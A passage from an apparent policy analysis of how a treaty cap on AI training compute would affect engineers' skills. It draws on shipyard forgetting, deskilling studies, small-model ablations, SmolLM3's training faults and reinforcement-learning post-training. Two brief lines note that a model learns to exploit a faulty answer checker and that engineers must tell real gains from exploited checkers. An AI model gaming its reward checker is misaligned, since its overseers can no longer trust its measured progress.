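The estimates can differ this much because nobody observes K. Economists infer it from output and labour, so anything else that changes the labour needed per ship can look like learning or forgetting. If a yard switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, its hours per ship will rise for a while, and an economist who counts only the number of ships may mistake that for forgetting. Thompson could control for the mix of products using his records. The learning may also have been smaller than it looked. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson found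 that the gains at one large yard, Calship, coincided with more capital equipment per worker and lower quality, which he measured by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures.

Aircraft raise the same difficulty. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studies Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose production depended on an uncertain commercial market, whereas most earlier work had used military aircraft. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes research on Lockheed's production as influential evidence for forgetting. It also discusses Nickelsburg and Pilarski, economists who analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They had watched production slow on an assembly line, and asked whether costs rise because workers forget or because of other disruptions.

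Even with a reliable value of r, the formula would need changes before anyone could apply it to AI training. An inexperienced factory still builds the aircraft but needs more hours of work, while an inexperienced training team may fail to finish a run. The formula also counts every aircraft equally, whereas under a cap a permitted run would have to count for less than a forbidden one. If engineers learned a tenth as much from a permitted run, the floor in the example would fall from 40 to 4. Nobody has measured how much permitted runs should count, but the weight is probably much higher for data preparation than for cluster operation.

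### Engineers who work with AI

A compute cap could reduce practice, and so could engineers' increasing delegation of their work to AI. There is some evidence on how this delegation affects skill.

In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without the tool. In these unassisted examinations, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the tool was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the tool did cause it, the doctors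 lost skill within months while still doing the same job every day.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run for the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, worked on tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The assistant did not make them reliably faster. Participants who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The experiment shows people failing to acquire a skill in a single session, so it gives no evidence of how fast an expert would lose one.

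Anthropic's engineers now delegate much of their coding to Claude. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither figure shows how much of the work involved large training runs or how closely people followed it.

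If the pilots are a guide, how much skill engineers keep could depend heavily on how closely they follow the work. An engineer who accepts Claude's changes to the training software whenever the tests pass gets little practice, even if she works full time on frontier runs, while one who checks each change still practises part of the skill. Engineers at a leading laboratory may therefore already be losing some skills, with no treaty in force. A study that compared them before and after a cap would have to separate this loss from any caused by the cap.

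Human skill may come to matter less, however, because the models that a cap leaves in use do not lose their skills between jobs. If Claude can write and repair distributed training software, a laboratory could let its engineers' hand-coding skills lapse and still have working software three years later. The engineers would still need to recognise when the model was wrong, a task similar to the diagnosis that the pilots found hardest. The model might also have little information about hardware released after its training, unless somebody updated it. How well it could run a very large job in place of experienced people depends on the AI systems of the time and cannot be predicted from research on human memory.

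### From laboratories and shipyards to AI engineers

Some of these results probably exaggerate how much an experienced engineer would forget. Most participants in the experiments had learned a task only recently, up to a standard such as one attempt without errors. Arthur and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that treat practice beyond that point as the most important protection against forgetting, but they had too little data of their own to test this properly. An engineer who has spent ten years on large models has had a lot of this extra practice, and would also continue with related work, which few of the experiments allowed.

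She would also have the old code, logs and manuals, which should help. But the pilots had written procedures in front of them, and four still failed to set the final approach course printed on their charts. Written instructions are most useful to someone who notices in time that she needs them, and the ability to notice this also fades without practice.

A laboratory could also lose skills when staff leave. If a tenth of its staff leave each year, 73 percent of the original team remains after three years and 35 percent after ten. Their replacements would never have worked on a training run above the cap, so they would have no old skill to revive. Nuclear weapons laboratories have faced the same generational change since they stopped full-scale tests. Experiments on individuals do not measure this loss, and Arthur and colleagues noted in 1998 that skills shared by a team needed more research.

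The direction of the findings seems more likely than the numbers to carry over to a training team. Occasional practice of the real task should slow the loss of skill, and the ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults is likely to fade sooner than the ability to follow routine procedures. There is no good reason to apply a shipyard's monthly rate of loss, or the half-life of skill at a medical procedure, to a training team.

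AI companies could produce better evidence from their own records. Some teams must already have gone a year or more between very large runs, and their companies could compare utilization, failed restarts and lost days before and after the gap. A decline would not necessarily mean that skills had faded, because the chips, network and model design would probably all have changed by the second run.

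## Training small models

Laboratories train many small models even without a compute cap. A frontier pretraining run costs too much to repeat until it works, so engineers settle the data, architecture and settings on smaller runs first. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its developers ran some of their tests on a model that uses only half a billion per token, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a manual from a company that hosts and publishes open AI models. Engineers under a cap could therefore continue much of their previous work. Whether this would keep them ready for a very large run depends on how much of what they learn from small runs also holds for large ones.

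### Predicting a large run

Many small runs are ablations, in which engineers change one thing, train again and compare the results. In Hugging Face's experience, engineers can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but they need a longer test before relying on a change that helps one.

To forecast how a large run will turn out, engineers train a scaling ladder of smaller models and record the final loss of each, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They then fit a curve:

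L(C) = E + AC⁻ᵇ

L is the loss and C is the training FLOP. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the team used, A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and b measures how quickly that part shrinks as compute increases. The team extends the curve to the planned run, trains the large model and compares its loss with the prediction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP end with losses of 3.10, 2.69 and 2.40. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.41 and the next by 0.29. On this curve, every tenfold increase multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor, 10⁻ᵇ. Here the factor is 0.29/0.41, or about 0.71, which makes b about 0.15. The removable part of the smallest model's loss is then 0.41/(1 − 0.71), or about 1.40, and E is 1.70. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is five tenfold steps above the smallest:

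L = 1.70 + 1.40 × 0.71⁵ ≈ 1.95

Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the third model had ended at a loss of 2.41 instead of 2.40, the same calculation would predict a loss of about 2.00 for the large run. On the original curve, a run of only 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP would reach that loss, so an error of 0.01 in one small run has the same effect as misjudging the large run's compute by a factor of 3.5. Teams train more than three models partly for this reason. Part of the skill is recognising which runs are too noisy or badly tuned to include.

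A cap would mainly limit which predictions engineers could check against results. They could still practice the whole procedure by using much smaller runs to predict the result of a run at the cap, then doing that run and comparing. They could check predictions for runs above the cap only against records of old runs, which used old methods.

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicts a model's loss on a task from the model's size and training data, then converts that loss into accuracy. The small models used 1 percent of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions came within two percentage points of the targets' accuracy. However, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance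 on some tasks levels off or gets worse as models grow. Its method, a neural network trained on the records of published models, had an average error of about 2 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

### Copying settings from a small model

A ladder works only if each model on it has good settings. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best rate usually changes with the model's width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) reports that the best rate for a simple network shifted by about a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192.

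The shift comes from how a network adds numbers. Each value in a hidden layer is a sum with one term for every value in the previous layer. At the start of training the parameters are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. Engineers allow for this by giving wider models smaller starting parameters. But a training step changes the parameters in directions that match the layer's inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, one step at the same learning rate changes a hidden layer's values about 16 times as much if the model is 16 times as wide.

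Lowering the learning rate for the whole model would create a different problem. The input embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, do not involve a sum over the width, so at a much lower rate they would hardly learn. The "maximal update parametrization" of Yang and colleagues therefore treats each part of the model separately. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096, it changes the settings as follows:

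| Part of the model | Learning rate with Adam | Typical size of starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by 16 | Divided by 4 |
| Output layer | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |

The usual method leaves all the learning rates unchanged and divides the output layer's starting parameters by only 4. The new rules also shrink the scores that a model uses to relate tokens to each other. With these changes, a training step has about the same effect on each layer at any width. The learning rate that gives the lowest loss then stays nearly the same as the model gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

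In their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with about 40 million parameters and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent of the compute needed to pretrain the large model, which performed about as well as a published GPT-3 model twice its size. The comparison was imperfect because a rerun of the original model mistakenly used a different form of attention. Numerical problems also made the large model diverge repeatedly, with its loss rising instead of falling, until the team switched to 32-bit arithmetic.

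Later tests support transfer across width more strongly than across depth (the number of layers). *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) compared two sets of rules for deeper models, and only one kept the best learning rate roughly the same. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a small 12-layer image model worked well on larger models of similar depth, but a much deeper model learned poorly with them. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) attributes most of the method's advantage to a single change, a much higher learning rate for the embeddings than for the rest of the model.

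These results matter for skill decay because they turn experience into written rules. Even if an engineer lost her feel for the right learning rate, her successor could still look up the table or use the software that Yang and colleagues released. Other teams, such as DeepSeek, fit their own rules. Hugging Face describes how DeepSeek tuned models at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and drew a line through the best settings. Many nearby settings worked almost as well, so the rule did not have to be exact.

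### SmolLM3, a small run in detail

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, in 2025 and published an unusually frank account of the work. The release post, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), gives 11.2 trillion training tokens and 24 days on 384 H100 chips. The usual formula puts the run's size at:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (11.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

This run used about a sixteenth of the compute of DeepSeek's V3 run, but its dataset was three-quarters as large. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit such a run with approval.

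The post credits 23 people. Hugging Face thinks the main pretraining work needs only "a handful of people", and that two or three could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. The playbook breaks down the computing time:

| Work | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, including downtime | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for later training stages | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
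| Restart and debugging | 384, then 192 | 3, then 4 | 46,080 |

The team ran more than 100 ablations. The ablations, the restart and debugging together took 58 percent as much computing time as the main run. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole project would have cost about $880,000.

Despite all this testing, the full run had four faults that the team had not noticed in the ablations. Within hours, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply. The engineers matched the drops to delays in reading from disk. Their 24-terabyte dataset was on a storage system shared with other teams, which had run short of space and was moving parts of the data elsewhere. The engineers copied the dataset to the disks inside each machine and kept a spare machine loaded with the data so they could immediately replace one that failed.

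The drops continued. The engineers reproduced them on single machines, which ruled out faulty hardware, and found that they were smaller when the planned run was shorter. The data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, was causing them by building an index that grew with the number of training steps. The team replaced it with the loader it had used for its previous model, SmolLM2.

The loss curve became noisier with the new loader. This reminded the team of a shuffling bug it had found a few years earlier. The loader was reading long files in order, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. The engineers shuffled the data in advance, which took about an hour.

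The relaunched run looked healthy for two days, but after about a trillion tokens SmolLM3 was scoring worse than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters. The loss was still falling, so it did not reveal the problem. Almost the only difference the team had not tested was that each copy of SmolLM3 was split across two chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model both ways, and the split version did worse. Both chips were using the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started with related parameters instead of independent ones. The team found and fixed the error within a day of noticing the poor scores, then restarted the run from the beginning.

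These faults appeared because the run was much longer than the tests, used more data or relied on code that the team had not checked, and none of them required thousands of chips. Engineers who train small models for a long time would therefore stay in practice at diagnosing unfamiliar faults, the kind of skill that the airline pilots had trouble with. The SmolLM3 team also relied heavily on its earlier work. It recognised the shuffling fault from memory and found the seed error by comparing the run with saved versions of SmolLM2. A team returning after three years might still have the saved models but no longer have the person who remembered the bug.

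Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. This is the opinion of experienced engineers, not a measurement. Small runs are cheap enough for a laboratory to do several a year, but an approval process could reduce the benefit. Under the draft treaty, a new data loader might go beyond the small modifications inspectors had approved in advance, so the team might have to stop and wait for approval.

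### Six models on both sides of the cap

A newer project shows how similar the work can be just below and just above a cap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six open language models. The table applies the usual formula to their pretraining and excludes later stages.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
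|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 22 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 36B, mixture-of-experts | 4.7 billion | 22 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 22 trillion | 9.2 × 10²³ |
| 375B, mixture-of-experts | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow four of these runs and forbid two. The four models trained on 22 trillion tokens share a dataset and a training recipe, and only the 32B model is above the cap. Their loss curves were nearly identical when the team rescaled them to a common size, so in this family, engineers could have learned much about the forbidden run from the permitted ones. But the largest of the four used only about nine times the compute of the smallest, so this result is weak evidence about a run a hundred times above the cap.

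The team made its main pretraining decisions through small experiments. It set learning rates with a rule fitted across model sizes. It chose its data mix based on the test scores it predicted for full-size models, which led it to use a large share of web text. Copying the mix that scored best in small models might have led to a different choice.

The K2 Team also released its code, training data, logs from 58 runs and 380 saved versions of the models. Engineers under a cap could use these records to study runs they could no longer carry out, including the exact data the models were trained on.

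### Faults that appear only in large models

Small runs could also give engineers false confidence. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face found that a newer optimizer, Muon, beat a standard version of Adam when properly tuned. At 3 billion parameters, Muon diverged more often, and the team went back to Adam. The seed error may have caused the divergence, but nobody has confirmed this, so it is unclear whether the larger model size was the cause.

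Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training, can pass quickly or ruin the run. Hugging Face says training becomes unstable more often at scale, while small models with good data and cautious learning rates rarely spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes never occurred in its chemistry models with fewer than ten layers and seemed more likely in deeper models.

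But engineers can often produce such faults in small models on purpose. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two faults known from large models by raising the learning rate. In one, the scores that relate tokens to each other grow until the model puts almost all its attention on a single token. In the other, the raw scores behind the model's predictions drift far from their normal range. The remedies that had worked in large models also worked in the small ones.

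Wortsman and colleagues also used small models to predict a failure in a larger one. Every model whose attention scores rose above about 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models, which suggested that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained it without the remedy, and it diverged. They also found that the gradients, which the optimizer uses to update each parameter, became smaller as models grew. In the largest model, the gradients were about as small as a constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, so the updates became too small. Reducing the constant improved the result. An engineer looking at one small model would have missed this problem, because it showed only in the trend across several sizes.

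Later work has reproduced more failures. *MSign* (2026) describes sudden training collapses in models with 5 million, 40 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and an optimizer change that prevented them in all four. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues studied what they call time-bomb spikes by training models with 404 million parameters on 240 tokens per parameter, 12 times the usual rule of thumb. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the run with the higher rate got steadily worse and never recovered.

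Rounding caused the failure. The model's raw prediction scores drifted to large values, and low-precision arithmetic then lost the small differences between them that determine the prediction. Lower precision made the failure happen sooner, while doing the final layer's arithmetic in 32 bits prevented it. A short test would have missed this fault at any model size, but a long test of a small model was enough to find it, with each run using only about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

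So engineers can study many large-run faults within a cap. But researchers had already met the faults that Wortsman and colleagues reproduced, for example in an image model with 22 billion parameters, so they knew what to look for. A fault that first appears at a size the cap forbids would still surprise a returning team. Wortsman and colleagues also dealt mainly with slow divergence, and researchers still disagree about fast spikes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows a spike in a model with two parameters, but lists the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem.

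How much practice engineers get also depends on their team's goal. A team that wants a good small model will avoid the risky settings that researchers deliberately used to reproduce these faults, so its engineers might go years without a serious spike unless somebody set up failures for them to practise on. They would also get less practice at deciding when to step in. *K2-V2* (2025), on the predecessor of K2-Horizon, describes a large run with many spikes. The team had tuned one setting at small scale to make spikes rarer, and during the run it went back to an earlier saved state only for wide, "malignant" ones. Telling these apart from harmless spikes takes judgment, and a mistake matters far less in a small run.

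### Which skills small runs exercise

No study has rated the eight skills this way, so the ratings below are inferences from these cases. They assume a laboratory that regularly trains models like SmolLM3 on a few hundred chips.

| Skill | Exercised | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Fully | A small model can use as much data as a frontier one, and the 3.7B K2-Horizon model used more than DeepSeek's V3 |
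| Architecture and hyperparameter choice | Fully | Frontier teams already do most of this work on small models, though nobody could check predictions above the cap |
| Distributed training software | Partly | SmolLM3 needed only two chips for each copy of the model, while much larger models need more complicated splits |
| Kernels and number formats | Partly | Small runs can reveal rounding faults, but small teams can often rely on existing routines |
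| Cluster operation | Partly | Engineers deal with storage and failed machines, but not with the failure rates of very large clusters |
| Managing a long run | Partly | A run can last a month, but serious spikes are rare and mistakes are cheap |
| Evaluation | Partly | Engineers track progress and catch hidden bugs, but a small model cannot do the hardest tasks |
| Coordinating a large team | Not at all | A handful of people can do the main pretraining work |

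## Post-training existing frontier-scale models

A laboratory that may not train a new frontier model can usually keep the ones it has. Post-training one of them is the closest legal substitute for frontier training, because the model is already full size. A trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2 takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is the memory of 25 H100s. Training all the parameters with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes each, because the chips also hold the gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters and two running averages for each parameter. That comes to 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s, not counting memory for the text being processed. SmolLM3 needed only two chips for each copy.

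Engineers who post-train a frontier-scale model have to split it across many chips, keep the chips synchronized and regularly save more than 10 terabytes of data in case something fails, as they would in pretraining. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need less compute and avoid much of this work, so a laboratory that relied on them would get less practice.

A firm can do a lot of frontier engineering without pretraining its own model, as the coding company Cursor has done. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, continued its pretraining on a data mix that emphasised code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. For the next version, Cursor wrote software that gathers scattered pieces of the model's parameter updates into complete matrices, processes them with the Muon optimizer and sends them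 back, working on other updates while it waits. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, all of this would count as post-training.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on written examples works much like pretraining with a smaller dataset. Reinforcement learning needs more machinery, because the model produces its own training text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical arrangement on 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, of which 64 generate answers and 16 train the model. One round goes as follows:

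1. The generators write 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems, using up to about 14,000 tokens per answer. Some answers take much longer than others, so chips that finish early may have nothing to do.
2. A checking program scores each answer, with 1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. If the checker has a fault, the model learns to exploit it. Programming tasks also need a working copy of the software in question, and Cursor uses earlier versions of its own model to set these up.
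3. The trainers compare each answer with the others for the same problem. If four of the 16 are correct, the average score is −0.5, so a correct answer is 1.5 above average and a wrong one 0.5 below. The trainers adjust the parameters to make the better answers more likely. A problem on which all 16 answers get the same score teaches the model nothing.
4. The trainers send the new parameters to the generators, which start on the next problems. For a trillion-parameter model this would mean moving about 2 terabytes each time.

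The team's longest run repeated the cycle 7,400 times and took 100,000 chip-hours. On 80 chips that is 52 days, with an update about every ten minutes.

If generators and trainers take turns, each spends time waiting for the other. Khatri and colleagues chose to run both continuously. The generators switch to the new parameters as soon as they arrive, even halfway through an answer, and the trainers wait only if they get eight steps ahead. This reached the same performance with less compute, but the trainers learn from answers from a slightly older version of the model, and engineers have to correct for that.

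Only the trainers have to run in sync. With the same split on 10,000 chips, about 2,000 would form a synchronous job, and the other 8,000 would generate answers in separate groups. If a generator failed, the team would lose some unfinished answers, whereas a failed chip in a large pretraining run can stop the whole run. Engineers would therefore get less practice at keeping a very large synchronous job running than the size of the cluster suggests.

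### When two programs disagree about one model

The generators normally run serving software optimised for speed, while the trainers run a different program. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical parameters. They use different low-level routines, add numbers in a different order and may round them differently.

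When a chip rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the result. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can store 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. A large model does billions of such additions for each token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two programs' probabilities token by token on an answer from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found differences even though the parameters were the same.

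The discrepancies matter because the trainers treat the answers as samples from the model they are updating. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) identifies two resulting problems. The updates push the parameters in a slightly wrong direction, and the finished model is tuned to the training program even though users will run it on the serving program. Engineers can correct the first problem by weighting each token by the trainers' probability divided by the generators'. If the trainers give a token a probability of 0.25 and the generators gave it 0.20, its weight is 1.25. Teams usually limit these weights so that a few odd tokens cannot dominate an update. The weights don't fix the second problem. For both problems, the paper proposes using FP16, another 16-bit format, which covers a narrower range of numbers but in finer steps, and can store 257.

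The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router scores groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to those with the highest scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which changes the result much more than the rounding itself does. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the corrections that engineers now use, including routines that give the same result however many requests a chip handles at once, and recording which experts the generators used so that the trainers can use the same ones.

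In the tests by Khatri and colleagues, doing the final layer's arithmetic in 32 bits raised the estimated ceiling on accuracy from 52 to 61 percent. An engineer who saw only the lower figure might have blamed the training data or the learning method. Post-training therefore gives engineers regular practice with kernels and number formats, work that small pretraining teams can often leave to others.

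### The largest published study

Khatri and colleagues did their work at Meta and used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total. They did most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, and wanted to find out whether engineers could predict a long reinforcement-learning run from its early stages. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of correct answers on held-out problems after C chip-hours of training, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is its ceiling. M is the number of chip-hours needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B measures how steeply performance rises.

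For the longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The prediction was close, with a ceiling (A) of 64.5 percent. A power law, the kind of curve that works for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100 percent from the same data. But the test was fairly easy, because the fitted values of M (about 10,900) and B (1.70) imply that the model had made 93 percent of its possible gain by the halfway point and 98 percent by the end. The test also only doubled the compute, while pretraining teams often extrapolate by a factor of 100.

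The comparisons between methods are more relevant to skill. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower performance ceilings, so a team that only did short runs could choose the wrong one. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 chip-hours because too many answers were hitting the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down when 10 to 15 percent of answers hit the limit, and they recommend watching this rate as a warning sign.

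Another method, GSPO, sometimes collapsed mid-run. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the team could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. With Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, the collapse returned after repeated restarts. The researchers looked for a bug but found none. Engineers who post-train large models would therefore practise some of the judgment that a long pretraining run demands, including when to stop restarting and change the method.

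Khatri and colleagues described scaling reinforcement learning as "more art than science", which suggests that much of the skill was still tacit in 2025. That may change, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws as compute grows. If this also holds for the largest language models, a returning team could look up settings that its predecessors had to find by trial and error.

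The draft treaty's list of approved techniques and its research restrictions also cover reinforcement-learning algorithms, so a laboratory could keep using a 2025 training recipe but do little to improve it.

### The growing share of compute

Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. The share of FLOP was probably even lower. When Epoch AI converts between cost and FLOP, it assumes 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, because generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

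Post-training compute has since grown quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85 percent of the compute went into "additional training and RL", which probably includes continued pretraining.

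Cursor specialises in one use of AI and started from a model that another company had pretrained, so its shares may be unusually high. None of these figures gives the current share at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Epoch AI says there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales.

Research on the best way to divide compute between pretraining and post-training does not show how laboratories divide it in practice. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier scaling laws for post-training took the pretrained model as given and did not account for how pretraining compute changes the returns to reinforcement learning. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the largest share of compute, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises and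 then falls as the total budget grows. A laboratory with more compute would therefore not always do best by shifting a larger share to post-training.

### What 10²³ FLOP allows

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek's V3, the usual formula of six operations per parameter for each token gives:

10²³ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 450 billion tokens

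That covers the updates. In reinforcement learning the model also has to generate each token first, which takes another two operations per parameter. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) includes generation in its compute budgets in this way. It also allows for an optional pass through a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the original that keeps the new version from drifting too far. The more of this work inspectors count, the fewer tokens the limit allows:

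| Work that counts towards the limit | Operations per parameter for each token | Tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 6 | 450 billion |
| Updates and generation | 8 | 340 billion |
| Updates, generation and a reference model | 10 | 270 billion |

These figures assume that the team trains on everything it generates. If it generates ten answers of equal length and keeps only the best one, each token it trains on takes 26 operations per parameter, and the limit allows about 104 billion such tokens. If generation didn't count toward the limit, the team could train on 450 billion. Some scoring methods require more compute because another large model judges each answer. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute for judging separately from generation and updates.

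The draft's definitions leave open which figure applies. They define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", with reinforcement learning and self-play as examples. An inspector could reasonably take this to include the whole cycle, including generation. A laboratory could answer that its generators never change a parameter and that the draft sets no FLOP limit on inference. It could also separate the two stages: generate answers for a month on its serving machines, store them, and then fine-tune the model on the best. The definitions are clearer about number formats. They count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a team could not generate more answers under the cap by using lower precision.

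The definition also does not say when one run ends and the next begins, so it is unclear whether a second run that continues from the result of the first gets a new allowance. The EU AI Act has a similar problem because its threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubts that this wording covers the compute behind reasoning models unless regulators interpret it very broadly.

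By any of the counts in the table, the limit would still allow what was, in early 2025, a lot of reinforcement learning. At Epoch's assumed utilization, R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours come to between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.1 × 10²² FLOP, so DeepSeek could have repeated that run under the limit. Cursor's later training of Composer 2.5 would have exceeded it. If the base model took as much pretraining compute as V3, and later training made up 85 percent of the total, that later training used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 190 times the limit. Engineers could therefore keep practising reinforcement learning at the scale of early 2025, but could not legally practise it at the scale of 2026.

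The limit also restricts how long a run on a large cluster can last. At 10 percent utilization, a thousand H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days, and ten thousand would reach it in just over a day. A team could spread the work over months by using fewer chips, as long as those chips had enough memory for the model.

The same limit also applies to continued pretraining of an existing model, and 450 billion tokens are 3 percent of the dataset DeepSeek used for V3. A team could practise choosing and cleaning text for a frontier model, but on a much smaller dataset than it would need after a breakout.

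### Which skills post-training exercises

The ratings below are inferences, like those for small models. They assume that a laboratory regularly post-trains a frontier-scale model in full, up to the limit of 10²³ FLOP.

| Skill | Exercised | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Partly | Engineers write problems and checkers and select text, but never assemble a dataset of many trillions of tokens |
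| Architecture and hyperparameter choice | Partly | They choose learning rates and batch sizes, but the old model fixes the architecture |
| Distributed training software | Fully | They split a full-size model across hundreds of chips and connect it to a second system that generates text |
| Kernels and number formats | Fully | Small numerical differences can spoil a run, so somebody has to understand the low-level arithmetic |
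| Cluster operation | Partly | Most chips generate text in separate groups, and large clusters reach the limit within days |
| Managing a long run | Partly | Runs can collapse and need judgment, but a long run at the limit has to use a modest number of chips |
| Evaluation | Fully | The model can attempt the hardest tasks, and engineers must tell real gains from exploited checkers |
| Coordinating a large team | Partly | The work needs several kinds of specialist, though probably fewer people than a frontier pretraining run |

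A laboratory can also buy some of this work from another company. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Fireworks provided the distributed infrastructure for Composer. In such a partnership neither company has all the skills, so a government planning a breakout would need staff from both.

### If a cap covered only pretraining

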